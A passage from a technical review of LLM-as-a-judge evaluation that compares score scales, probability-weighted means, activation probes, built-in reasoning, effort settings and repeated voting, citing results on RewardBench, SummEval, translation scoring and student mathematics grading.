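A finer scale seems like an easy way to avoid ties, especially for a developer who can't get the probabilities. Wang and colleagues repeated the pointwise tests with scores from 1 to 99. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

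| Judge | Explanation | Mode, 9 points | Mode, 99 points | Mean, 9 points | Mean, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2 | 72.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

The finer scale helped the mode only when the judge explained first. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 20% of pairs on the 99-point scale, even more often than on the coarser scale. GPT-4o concentrates probability on round numbers, so in practice it uses far fewer than 99 scores. On MT-Bench with an explanation, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, compared with only 0.002 for each number next to a multiple of five.

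The mode can also jump when the scale changes. Suppose a judge puts 55% on "7" and 45% on "6". On a finer scale, the 55% might split evenly between 70 and 75, while the 45% all stays on 60. The mode is now 60, although 55% of the probability is still on 70 or higher. The mean and median move much less. Wang and colleagues proved that rounding a continuous distribution to whole numbers shifts its median by at most half a point, but that there is no similar limit for the mode.

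A developer who needs whole-number scores can round the mean on the 99-point scale. Without an explanation, this gave an accuracy of 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, almost as good as the unrounded mean. On the nine-point scale, rounding brought back many of the ties, and accuracy was only 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama.

However, a limit in OpenAI's API may have put GPT-4o without an explanation at a disadvantage on the 99-point scale. The API returns only the 20 most probable tokens. On RewardBench, these covered 88% of the probability without an explanation and more than 99% with one, where the distribution was narrower. A scale with at most 20 possible scores largely avoids the problem.

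### What the activations add

Even the full score distribution may leave out information the model computed while producing it. A model processes its prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted errors such as a wrong name or date into summaries and traced how two 32-layer judges, Prometheus and the Llama 3-based Themis, arrived at a rating. In both, the early layers registered the changed words, and attention then carried the information to the position where the rating would appear. The rating became readable in the activations only around layer 25 in Prometheus and 26 in Themis.

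*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tests how much these activations reveal about quality. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored SummEval summaries without writing an explanation, and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they selected the 42 to 87 features that responded differently to good and bad summaries, then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the median expert rating from them.

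The probes were trained on 1,280 summaries. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between predictions and expert ratings on the other 320. The judge's own score is the weighted mean, rounded to a whole number.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
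| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, but the comparison favours it because it learned from expert ratings and the judge didn't. On fluency, for example, the experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while both judges usually scored lower. Krippendorff's alpha penalizes this difference in scale even when the judges rank the summaries partly correctly. Their unrounded fluency scores had a Kendall's tau with the expert ratings of 0.251 for Gemma and 0.299 for Qwen.

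For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another predictor on the same expert ratings, using only the judge's five score probabilities. On fluency, its alpha was 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, so most of the gap came from the scale. The probe trained on activations still scored about 0.2 higher. It beat the best predictor based on the judge's output in seven of eight cases, although its lead on relevance was within the margin of error.

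These results make it likely that some information about quality gets lost before the judge gives a score. They don't show that the judge used this information, or that an explanation would recover it. The training and test sets also shared articles and summarization systems, though a probe based on surface features such as sentence length and punctuation performed poorly.

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found a similar gap when judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Three open models judged each solution by answering yes or no. The researchers ranked the solutions by the probability of "yes", and separately by a probe trained on the model's activations. If a person could review only the most doubtful 5% of solutions, the probe would catch a larger share of the errors than the probability did for every model and dataset, by a median of 7.4 percentage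 points. The probe's rankings got worse when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another with different settings. A developer would therefore need labelled examples from the task at hand, as well as access to the model's activations.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Developers who run an open model can read its token probabilities directly, as most of these studies did. Commercial interfaces vary in whether they provide them. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for the 20 most probable tokens and the logarithms of their probabilities (logprobs) from GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI had not offered logprobs for any reasoning model since o1-preview in 2024. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support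 removed?*, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Turning reasoning off sometimes restores the model's probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from both models with reasoning effort set to "none". But the list of probabilities was empty when the developer also required the answer in a fixed data format, which many evaluation tools do by default. Google's library rejected a similar request for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*.

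These reports concern models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and OpenAI warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A developer can send one test request to check whether a judge returns probabilities. If it does, the developer then has to find the token that contains the score. This is easy if the answer is only a digit, but an explanation may contain other numbers. Wang and colleagues used the last position where score tokens had more than half of the probability, unless the prompt fixed the score's position.

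If probabilities aren't available, a developer can sample the score several times and average the results, as G-Eval did with GPT-4. A reasoning model reasons anew for each sample, so the average includes variation that the probabilities after a single trace would miss. The developer can also turn reasoning off or use an open model, which makes most sense if a small test against human ratings shows that the reasoning adds little.

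If the budget allows only one answer per text, Wang and colleagues' results favour asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a score from 1 to 99. The scores it wrote this way reached 86.1% on RewardBench, compared with 84.0% when it wrote a score from 1 to 9 without an explanation. Using the model's probabilities to calculate a mean score on the nine-point scale, also without an explanation, reached 88.0% and needed only one output token. On MT-Bench, the written 99-point score with an explanation did slightly better than that mean, at 83.8% against 83.2%.

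## The same judge with and without built-in reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only short explanations by ordinary models. Reasoning models produce a much longer built-in trace, which researchers can turn off in many of them to run the same judge on the same texts with and without it. When the trace can't be turned off, they compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one of similar size, usually from the same family. The two models also differ in training, so a gap between their results may not come from the reasoning itself.

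Reasoning clearly helped when a judge had to pick the better of two labelled answers, but it more often lowered agreement with human ratings of summaries and translations.

### Small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judge saw two answers from RewardBench in both orders and chose the better one. The yardstick was the benchmark's labels. These are the accuracies in percent, with reasoning off and on:

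| Section | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

The 4B model gained most from reasoning in the Chat Hard and Reasoning sections. In many Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer is tempting because it is eloquent but wrong, or solves a slightly different task from the one the user set. Reasoning changed 22.5% of the Chat Hard verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. In the Reasoning section, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. In ordinary chat, both modes were right on 93% of items, so there was little to correct.

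The smallest model's accuracy stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning. It gave no readable verdict on 7% of Chat Hard items and 4% of Safety items. If those items were counted as errors, it was right on about half of the rest, which is no better than guessing.

Reasoning wasn't the best method for Safety. A rubric without reasoning raised the 4B model to 95.3% and the 1.7B model to 84.5%, though it lowered the 0.6B model to 44.0%. But the researchers wrote each rubric knowing which part of the benchmark it was for. The one for dangerous requests tells the judge that refusing is correct, which is most of the information it needs. A developer with a mixed set of requests can't supply that information in advance. Jayarao and colleagues didn't combine a rubric with reasoning, so it's unclear whether the two gains would add up.

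Reasoning also helped in other languages. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, it raised the 4B model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%, with most of the gain again coming from the Reasoning and Chat Hard sections.

The bias tests used 1,000 RewardBench items, each changed in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict. The table gives the 4B model's average consistency in percent.

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
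|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming an answer's author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Naming the author's demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Some of this is probably a by-product of higher accuracy. A judge that has found the error in one answer is less likely to change its verdict than one that is guessing. The results of swapping the answers fit this explanation. Consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% in the Reasoning section, where accuracy also rose sharply, and didn't change in ordinary chat. When an author was named, the reasoning judge was slightly less consistent than the non-reasoning judge on Chat Hard (83.7% against 85.7%). A pointwise judge can't favour the first of two answers,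 but padding and famous names could still affect its scores.

### What the reasoning cost

Jayarao and colleagues estimate that reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation for the 4B model. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for reasoning.

The estimate for reasoning looks low because it includes reading the prompt, which takes the same computation in both modes. Computation for output alone rose by a factor of 3.6 on Safety and 7.3 on the Reasoning section. At the usual five-to-one ratio of output to input prices, the same runs would cost roughly 2.4 to 4.8 times as much with reasoning.

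With reasoning off, the judge still wrote far more than a verdict, and its output took 18% to 30% as much computation as its prompt. If it had given only a verdict, the increase from reasoning would have been larger.

### Where reasoning helps and where it does harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They again had the judge choose between two answers and again scored its choices against the benchmarks' labels. With reasoning off, they prompted the judge for a short explanation before its verdict, so the study compares a brief explanation with a long reasoning trace.

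The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small for safety and knowledge, and there reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. These are the overall figures:

| Judge | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Tokens used, on relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

For someone using the 1.7B model, moving to the 4B model would be a better choice than turning on reasoning. The 4B model without reasoning was more accurate than the 1.7B model with it, and has only a little over twice as many parameters. The same isn't true of moving from the 4B model to the 8B, because without reasoning the 8B model was barely more accurate than the 4B.

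Zhang and colleagues also read individual verdicts and found three patterns, giving an example of each. Reasoning helps when a judge has to verify something, is redundant when the better answer is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations.

The first is a mathematics problem that reduces to counting the factors of 7 in 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. One solution undercounted the factors from 49. Without reasoning, the judge preferred that solution for its more detailed explanations, but with reasoning it calculated 7 + 1 and chose the correct one.

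In the redundant case, two answers explain why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge got this right both with and without built-in reasoning.

Reasoning made the verdict worse on a multiple-choice question that involves testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge chose the better answer. With reasoning, it criticized that answer for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork works better than a 256 Hz one, decided that a different option was correct, and chose the worse answer. This example is less convincing than the other two because the judge's mistake about the correct option may be a gap in its knowledge, and its original verdict was partly based on the better answer being more detailed, which is a poor reason to choose it.

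### Sending only some items to the reasoning mode

If reasoning helps on some items and hurts on others, a developer could switch it on only where it is likely to help. On Chat Hard, the 4B model scored 78.8% with reasoning on every item. Choosing the right mode for each item would raise the score to 82.8%, because it would include the items that the model judges correctly only without reasoning.

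Zhang and colleagues trained a router to make this choice. It is a small neural network that reads a numerical representation of the question and both answers, and decides which mode the judge should use. They ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it took. The basic version of the router solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

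Here $\pi$ is the router's rule for choosing a mode, $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the cost relative to judging without reasoning, and $C$ is the budget.

A router trained on one mix of questions may do badly on another. The full method, RACER, therefore optimizes for the worst case among mixes close to the training data. It does this by giving more weight to the items the judge gets wrong under the router's current choices. At the setting used in the benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. RACER can also give more weight to expensive items to protect the budget, but the benchmark tests did not use this option.

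They also tried the router on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and a reasoning model made by training it on DeepSeek-R1 traces. Accuracy was 67.3% without reasoning and 79.9% with reasoning on every item, at 4.1 times the cost. The router reached 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost. Choosing which items got reasoning at random gave 76.1% at 3.2 times the cost, so the router was finding items where reasoning helped. On the Qwen3 models, the router beat the best of three earlier routing methods by at most about one percentage point.

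A simpler method, asking the judge whether it needs to reason, failed because the Qwen3 models answered yes for more than 99% of the items.

The router learned from labelled pairs, and none of these studies tested a router on pointwise scores. A developer with a few hundred human ratings could try a cruder method, such as turning reasoning on only for the criteria where it brings the judge's scores closer to the human ratings.

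### Scoring summaries and translations

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, compared reasoning models' pointwise scores with human ratings. They used G-Eval's prompts for summaries. For translations, they used GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that has the judge list the errors and grade how serious each one is. They paired each reasoning model with an ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training, and the models labelled "R1" below are smaller ones trained on its traces. OpenAI hasn't said which ordinary model is closest to o3-mini, so pairing it with GPT-4o-mini was a guess.

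In each cell, the reasoning model comes first and the ordinary one second. The summary columns give Kendall's tau and the translation columns give Pearson's *r*, both for individual texts. o3-mini ran at its highest effort setting.

| Pair | SummEval | Eval4NLP | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351, 0.399 | 0.583, 0.630 | 0.364, 0.490 | 0.398, 0.394 | 0.441, 0.512 |
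| R1 Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315, 0.375 | 0.556, 0.624 | 0.421, 0.590 | 0.365, 0.420 | 0.451, 0.522 |
| R1 Qwen 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.355, 0.393 | 0.564, 0.619 | 0.388, 0.521 | 0.338, 0.390 | 0.465, 0.519 |
| R1 Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174, 0.228 | 0.368, 0.488 | 0.310, 0.476 | 0.325, 0.335 | 0.410, 0.421 |
| o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0.337, 0.346 | 0.644, 0.634 | 0.577, 0.410 | 0.421, 0.435 | 0.568, 0.487 |

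The ordinary model agreed better with people in 21 of the 25 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involved o3-mini, and two of those were large. Eval4NLP is a second set of summaries whose human scores aren't public, so the models can't have memorized them. Reasoning did no better there, except for a very small gain with o3-mini.

The SummEval averages combine very different results on individual criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than V3 on consistency (0.565 against 0.331), which requires checking a summary's facts against the article, and much worse on fluency (0.157 against 0.356). o3-mini showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than GPT-4o-mini on consistency (0.242 against 0.430) and slightly better on fluency (0.311 against 0.263). Across the five pairs, reasoning models won on consistency twice and on fluency three times. Relevance was the only criterion with the same result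 in every pair, and the ordinary model won each time.

Most of these models wrote longer traces about texts they gave low scores. For o3-mini, the correlation between trace length and translation score was −0.47, presumably because each translation error takes some words to describe. Longer traces were only weakly associated with smaller scoring errors. The correlation was −0.12, so trace length accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in scoring error.

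In one good reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1, acting as a translation judge, flagged that a German translation had turned "furthest south" into "further south" and had translated the name of the agency Statistics Norway as though it were an ordinary phrase. In a bad trace, the judge identified two minor problems with wording and structure but treated them as more serious than they were. The usual scoring scheme deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so calling two minor errors major would change a translation's score from −2 to −10.

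Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, found a similar weakness when they tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two smaller models against expert scores for translations from 2024. The judges still found errors in translations the experts had marked error-free, and tended to write needlessly long reasoning traces about easy cases. The analysis included no matching ordinary models, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the problem. But when the researchers trained the models on short traces that imitate how human annotators work, their own traces became about 35 times shorter and agreement improved, so these judges evidently didn't need more reasoning.

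Even the best judges had trouble with individual translations. For English–Spanish, all four had an accuracy of exactly 68.0%, whether they read the original text, a reference translation or both. The measure, a version of the pairwise accuracy that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, treats small score differences as ties, with the cutoff set to maximize accuracy. The identical results suggest that the judges could do no better than calling every pair a tie. The two smaller models also had constant results on the other two language pairs, so their agreement with the experts came from ranking whole translation systems.

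These reasoning models are from 2024 and early 2025, and Larionov and colleagues note that they didn't test models whose reasoning can be turned on and off. Such models might show a smaller gap because both modes share the same training. Even so, the results suggest that a gain on RewardBench may not carry over to agreement with human ratings of summaries or translations.

### Agreement with people and agreement with larger models

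Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small judges, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and the reasoning models built on it. On SummEval, they compared the judges' scores with human ratings. They also had the judges score 80 conversations based on MT-Bench's questions from 1 to 5, and compared those scores with the scores of two much larger language models. The table gives Spearman's rho:

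| Judge | SummEval, with people | MT-Bench, with larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.372 |

The judge with reasoning agreed less with people on the study's only human ratings, but someone who saw only the second column would choose it, because its agreement there is more than twice as high. The smaller pair shows the same reversal, so it probably isn't specific to one model.

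There are at least two possible explanations. MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding questions, and reasoning may have made the scores for those conversations more accurate. Or the reasoning judges may reward similar things to the larger models, one of which (GPT-OSS-120B) is a reasoning model, whether or not people would agree. The study can't separate these explanations because it changed both the task and the standard the judges were compared against, but human ratings of the same 80 conversations would.

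In Laddha and colleagues' SummEval results, plain Phi-4 correlated better with human scores than the reasoning version did on coherence, consistency and fluency, and slightly worse on relevance (0.482 against 0.492). Its scores were also closer to the human ones, with a mean squared error of 1.26 against 1.84. These results don't support their recommendation to use reasoning models for open-ended scoring. However, all the judges could write up to 8,192 tokens, so plain Phi-4 may have written some reasoning of its own.

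### Why checking an answer gains more than rating fluency

Suppose an answer states that 17% of 2,350 is 389.5. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a judge has to work out 10% (235) and 7% (164.5), add them to get 399.5, and compare that with the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a judge that must give its verdict immediately has little room for these steps. A reasoning trace lets it write down 235 and 164.5, add them, and check the total before giving its verdict.

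Now suppose a summary contains the sentence "Trains will runs again on Friday." The judge can see the error without extra reasoning. Whether the summary deserves a 3 or a 4 for fluency depends on how strict the human raters were, which the judge can't calculate from the text.

On safety questions, whether a refusal was right depends on a policy, which explains why a rubric helped so much. On knowledge questions, a longer reasoning trace is unlikely to supply a fact the judge never learned, such as one about tuning forks. Training probably adds to these differences, because developers mostly train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

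If reasoning helps because the judge has to solve the problem, giving it the solution should remove most of the benefit. Laddha and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave judges a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The judges either answered in at most 10 tokens or reasoned first, using up to 8,192 tokens. Laddha and colleagues then compared the judges' decisions with those of a program that checked whether the final answers matched.

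On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that could run with or without reasoning were more accurate without it. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on one set of word problems, for example, fell from 97.7% to 91.6% when it reasoned first. The same model gained a great deal from reasoning in Jayarao and colleagues' tests, where the main comparison included no reference answer. When they added a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's accuracy in the Reasoning section rose from 77.1% to 85.7% with reasoning still off. A reference answer can therefore provide part of the benefit of reasoning.

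The results on general questions don't fit as well, because eight of the 13 judges did better with reasoning even though they had the correct answer. Qwen3 4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where a solver has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the sentences, but a judge that has the correct answer shouldn't need to interpret them. Perhaps ten tokens were too few for the judge to match a solution's wording to the reference.

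### Grading students' mathematics

Marking a student's solution involves both kinds of judgement, because the grader has to check the steps and then decide how many points to deduct for each mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, with 16 answers to each of 14 problems. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and a transcription of the student's work. It analysed the steps before giving a score, which was then compared with an expert's score.

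| Judge | Mean squared error | Exactly the expert's score | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person graded 50 of the answers and matched the expert's score exactly on 82% of them, with a mean squared error of 0.18 and no difference of two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. The study shows that models that solve this kind of mathematics almost perfectly can reason through a solution and still mark it very differently from a teacher. It doesn't show how much the reasoning helped, because all four judges reasoned before scoring.

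Mao and colleagues examined 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about the severity of an error, and the judge often gave partial credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation when the marking scheme gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation. DeepSeek-R1 was too harsh on minor errors in a translation, while Gemini 3 Pro was too lenient with students, so the two judges don't share a general tendency toward high or low scores.

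The judges did better on solutions by language models told to write like students than on students' own solutions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of the model-written solutions and was off by two points or more on 12.8%. The students' mistakes were more varied, and the next step in their solutions was harder for a language model to predict. Rewriting the solutions in a different style didn't close the gap. A developer who tested Gemini 3 Pro only on model-written solutions would therefore expect fewer than half as many serious marking errors as it made on students' work.

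## Higher effort, repeated scoring and panels of judges

After choosing a judge, a developer can spend more on each score by raising the effort setting, running the judge several times or adding other models. In most scoring tasks, the extra spending has improved agreement with people only a little, though it has improved agreement more where the judge has to find a mistake.

### Effort settings at Khan Academy

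Frohn compared higher effort with repeated scoring on real student work. At Khan Academy, an online teaching organisation, students answer a multiple-choice mathematics question and then explain their thinking to an AI assistant. A judge decides whether the conversation meets each of two or three criteria. Frohn used 900 conversations about three questions, for a total of 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three trained raters also made each decision, and Frohn compared the judge's decisions with their majority verdict.

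The prompt called for up to 25 words of reasoning before the verdict, so even a judge with built-in reasoning switched off wrote a short chain of thought. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges' single-call verdicts and the human verdicts.

| Effort | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.713 | not offered |
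| Low | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| Medium | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

Across all five models, accuracy rose significantly with effort, but no single step between effort levels was significant. This isn't surprising, since accuracy didn't move in the same direction for every model. GPT-5.4 gained 0.059 at low effort and then levelled off, while the two smaller GPT models lost about 0.05 at low effort and regained it at medium.

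The next table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per call and the dollar cost of 1,000 calls at March 2026 prices. Frohn estimated both from 20 conversations.

| Effort | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0; 0.27 | 0; 0.95 | 0; 3.22 | 0; 0.67 | not offered |
| Low | 70; 0.36 | 40; 1.15 | 42; 3.95 | 0; 0.65 | 100; 3.88 |
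| Medium | 119; 0.43 | 108; 1.47 | 96; 4.79 | 716; 2.81 | 120; 4.11 |
| High | 181; 0.51 | 194; 1.85 | 188; 6.12 | 417; 1.91 | 124; 4.13 |

The names of the settings don't reliably show how much a judge reasons. Gemini 3 Flash didn't reason at all at low effort, which explains why its kappa hardly changed from the minimal setting, and it reasoned more at medium than at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 100 to 124 tokens at every setting. Because its amount of reasoning barely varied, we can learn almost nothing about the value of reasoning from its flat results.

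Frohn then looked for the settings that no other setting beat on both cost and kappa. This cost frontier runs from GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning (0.750 for 27 cents) through GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash at high effort and Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort to Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort (0.794 for 3.88 dollars). By the figures in the tables, GPT-5.4 Mini at high effort belongs on it too, but Frohn leaves it out. The most accurate setting on the frontier costs 14 times as much as the cheapest, and its kappa is 0.044 higher. If the yes and no verdicts were evenly split, that would be about two more correct decisions in every hundred.

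### Effort on proofs and agent records

Other studies from 2026 also found that the value of effort depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high effort. Its reasoning grew from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61, but its agreement on which proofs should pass was 0.840 both times. Ten decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out. On a different sample, agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. Perhaps 2,400 tokens was already as much reasoning as Gemini could use.

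*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compared judges with human labels on the work of agents that operate a computer. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, identified which subgoal an agent was pursuing almost as well as people did (97.0% against 98.4%). A small model at high effort was often better value than a large one at low effort. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. But some models did better without reasoning than at low effort, as Frohn's smaller judges did. As effort rose, Terra and Sol also generally got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they became too optimistic.

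A developer could try using higher effort only where it is needed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which is about agents rather than judges, tested a simple version of this, starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a failure. This matched or beat running everything at top effort, but it needs a reliable way to check whether an answer is correct, and no such check exists for a coherence score.

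### When the judge already has the answer

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that effort had no effect on judges' accuracy. Ten reasoning models judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Each judge worked at low and medium effort with three prompts of different lengths, making 60 versions. Average accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at medium.

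The experiment was a weak test of whether higher effort helps. The prompt contained the correct answer, so the judge mostly had to decide whether another answer was equivalent to it. A score of 96.5% also left little room for improvement. And the labels came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its label, and a person labeled only the remaining 47 items. If more effort had helped a few judges catch a mistake that most of them made, the study would have counted those few as wrong.

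The 47 hand-labelled items are therefore the most informative. On these, accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 64.2% at medium. Changing the effort changed 13.5% of the verdicts, but about as often for the worse as for the better. The study supports choosing low effort over medium when an answer key is available, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because every version used some reasoning.

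The choice of model mattered more. Average accuracy ranged only from 94.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 97.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, but the judges made different kinds of error. Accepting an incorrect answer accounted for 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, compared with 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have been lenient because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

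Longer prompts made most judges stricter. The share of judging errors that were too lenient fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. Under the longest prompt, the judge must reject a response with one critical error even if its final answer looks plausible, so this prompt partly changes what "correct" means.

### Rating scales and the choice of model

In a second experiment, the same ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared four rating scales, converting every score back to the 1–7 range, but didn't vary effort. The table shows the average size of the judges' errors on each sentence and how far their average toxicity score was from the human average, both in points on the seven-point scale.

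| Scale | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity | Average shift, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The −3 to 3 scale worked poorly for toxicity, probably because the judges treated 0 as "neutral", when a harmless sentence should get −3. Changing only the scale moved one judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points. Prompts that explained the scale in detail reduced the problem.

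The finer scales did best, though part of their lead may come from rounding. The human score is an average such as 3.4, so a judge that can give only whole numbers from 1 to 7 will be off by about a quarter of a point on average, even if its judgement is perfect. Still, the result fits Wang, Zhang and Choi's finding that GPT-4o's written scores improved on a 99-point scale when it wrote an explanation first.

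Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, five models came first at least once on sentiment and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 was first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth of ten in two others. A developer who tests judges with only one prompt and one scale may therefore pick a model that does well only in that combination.

### Why seven votes did so little

Frohn also ran four of the judges up to seven times per criterion and took the majority verdict, a method called self-consistency. The extra runs used temperature 1 and each model's lowest effort setting. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, which here measures how well a judge's seven verdicts agreed with one another.

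| Judge | One call, temperature 0 | One call, temperature 1 | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
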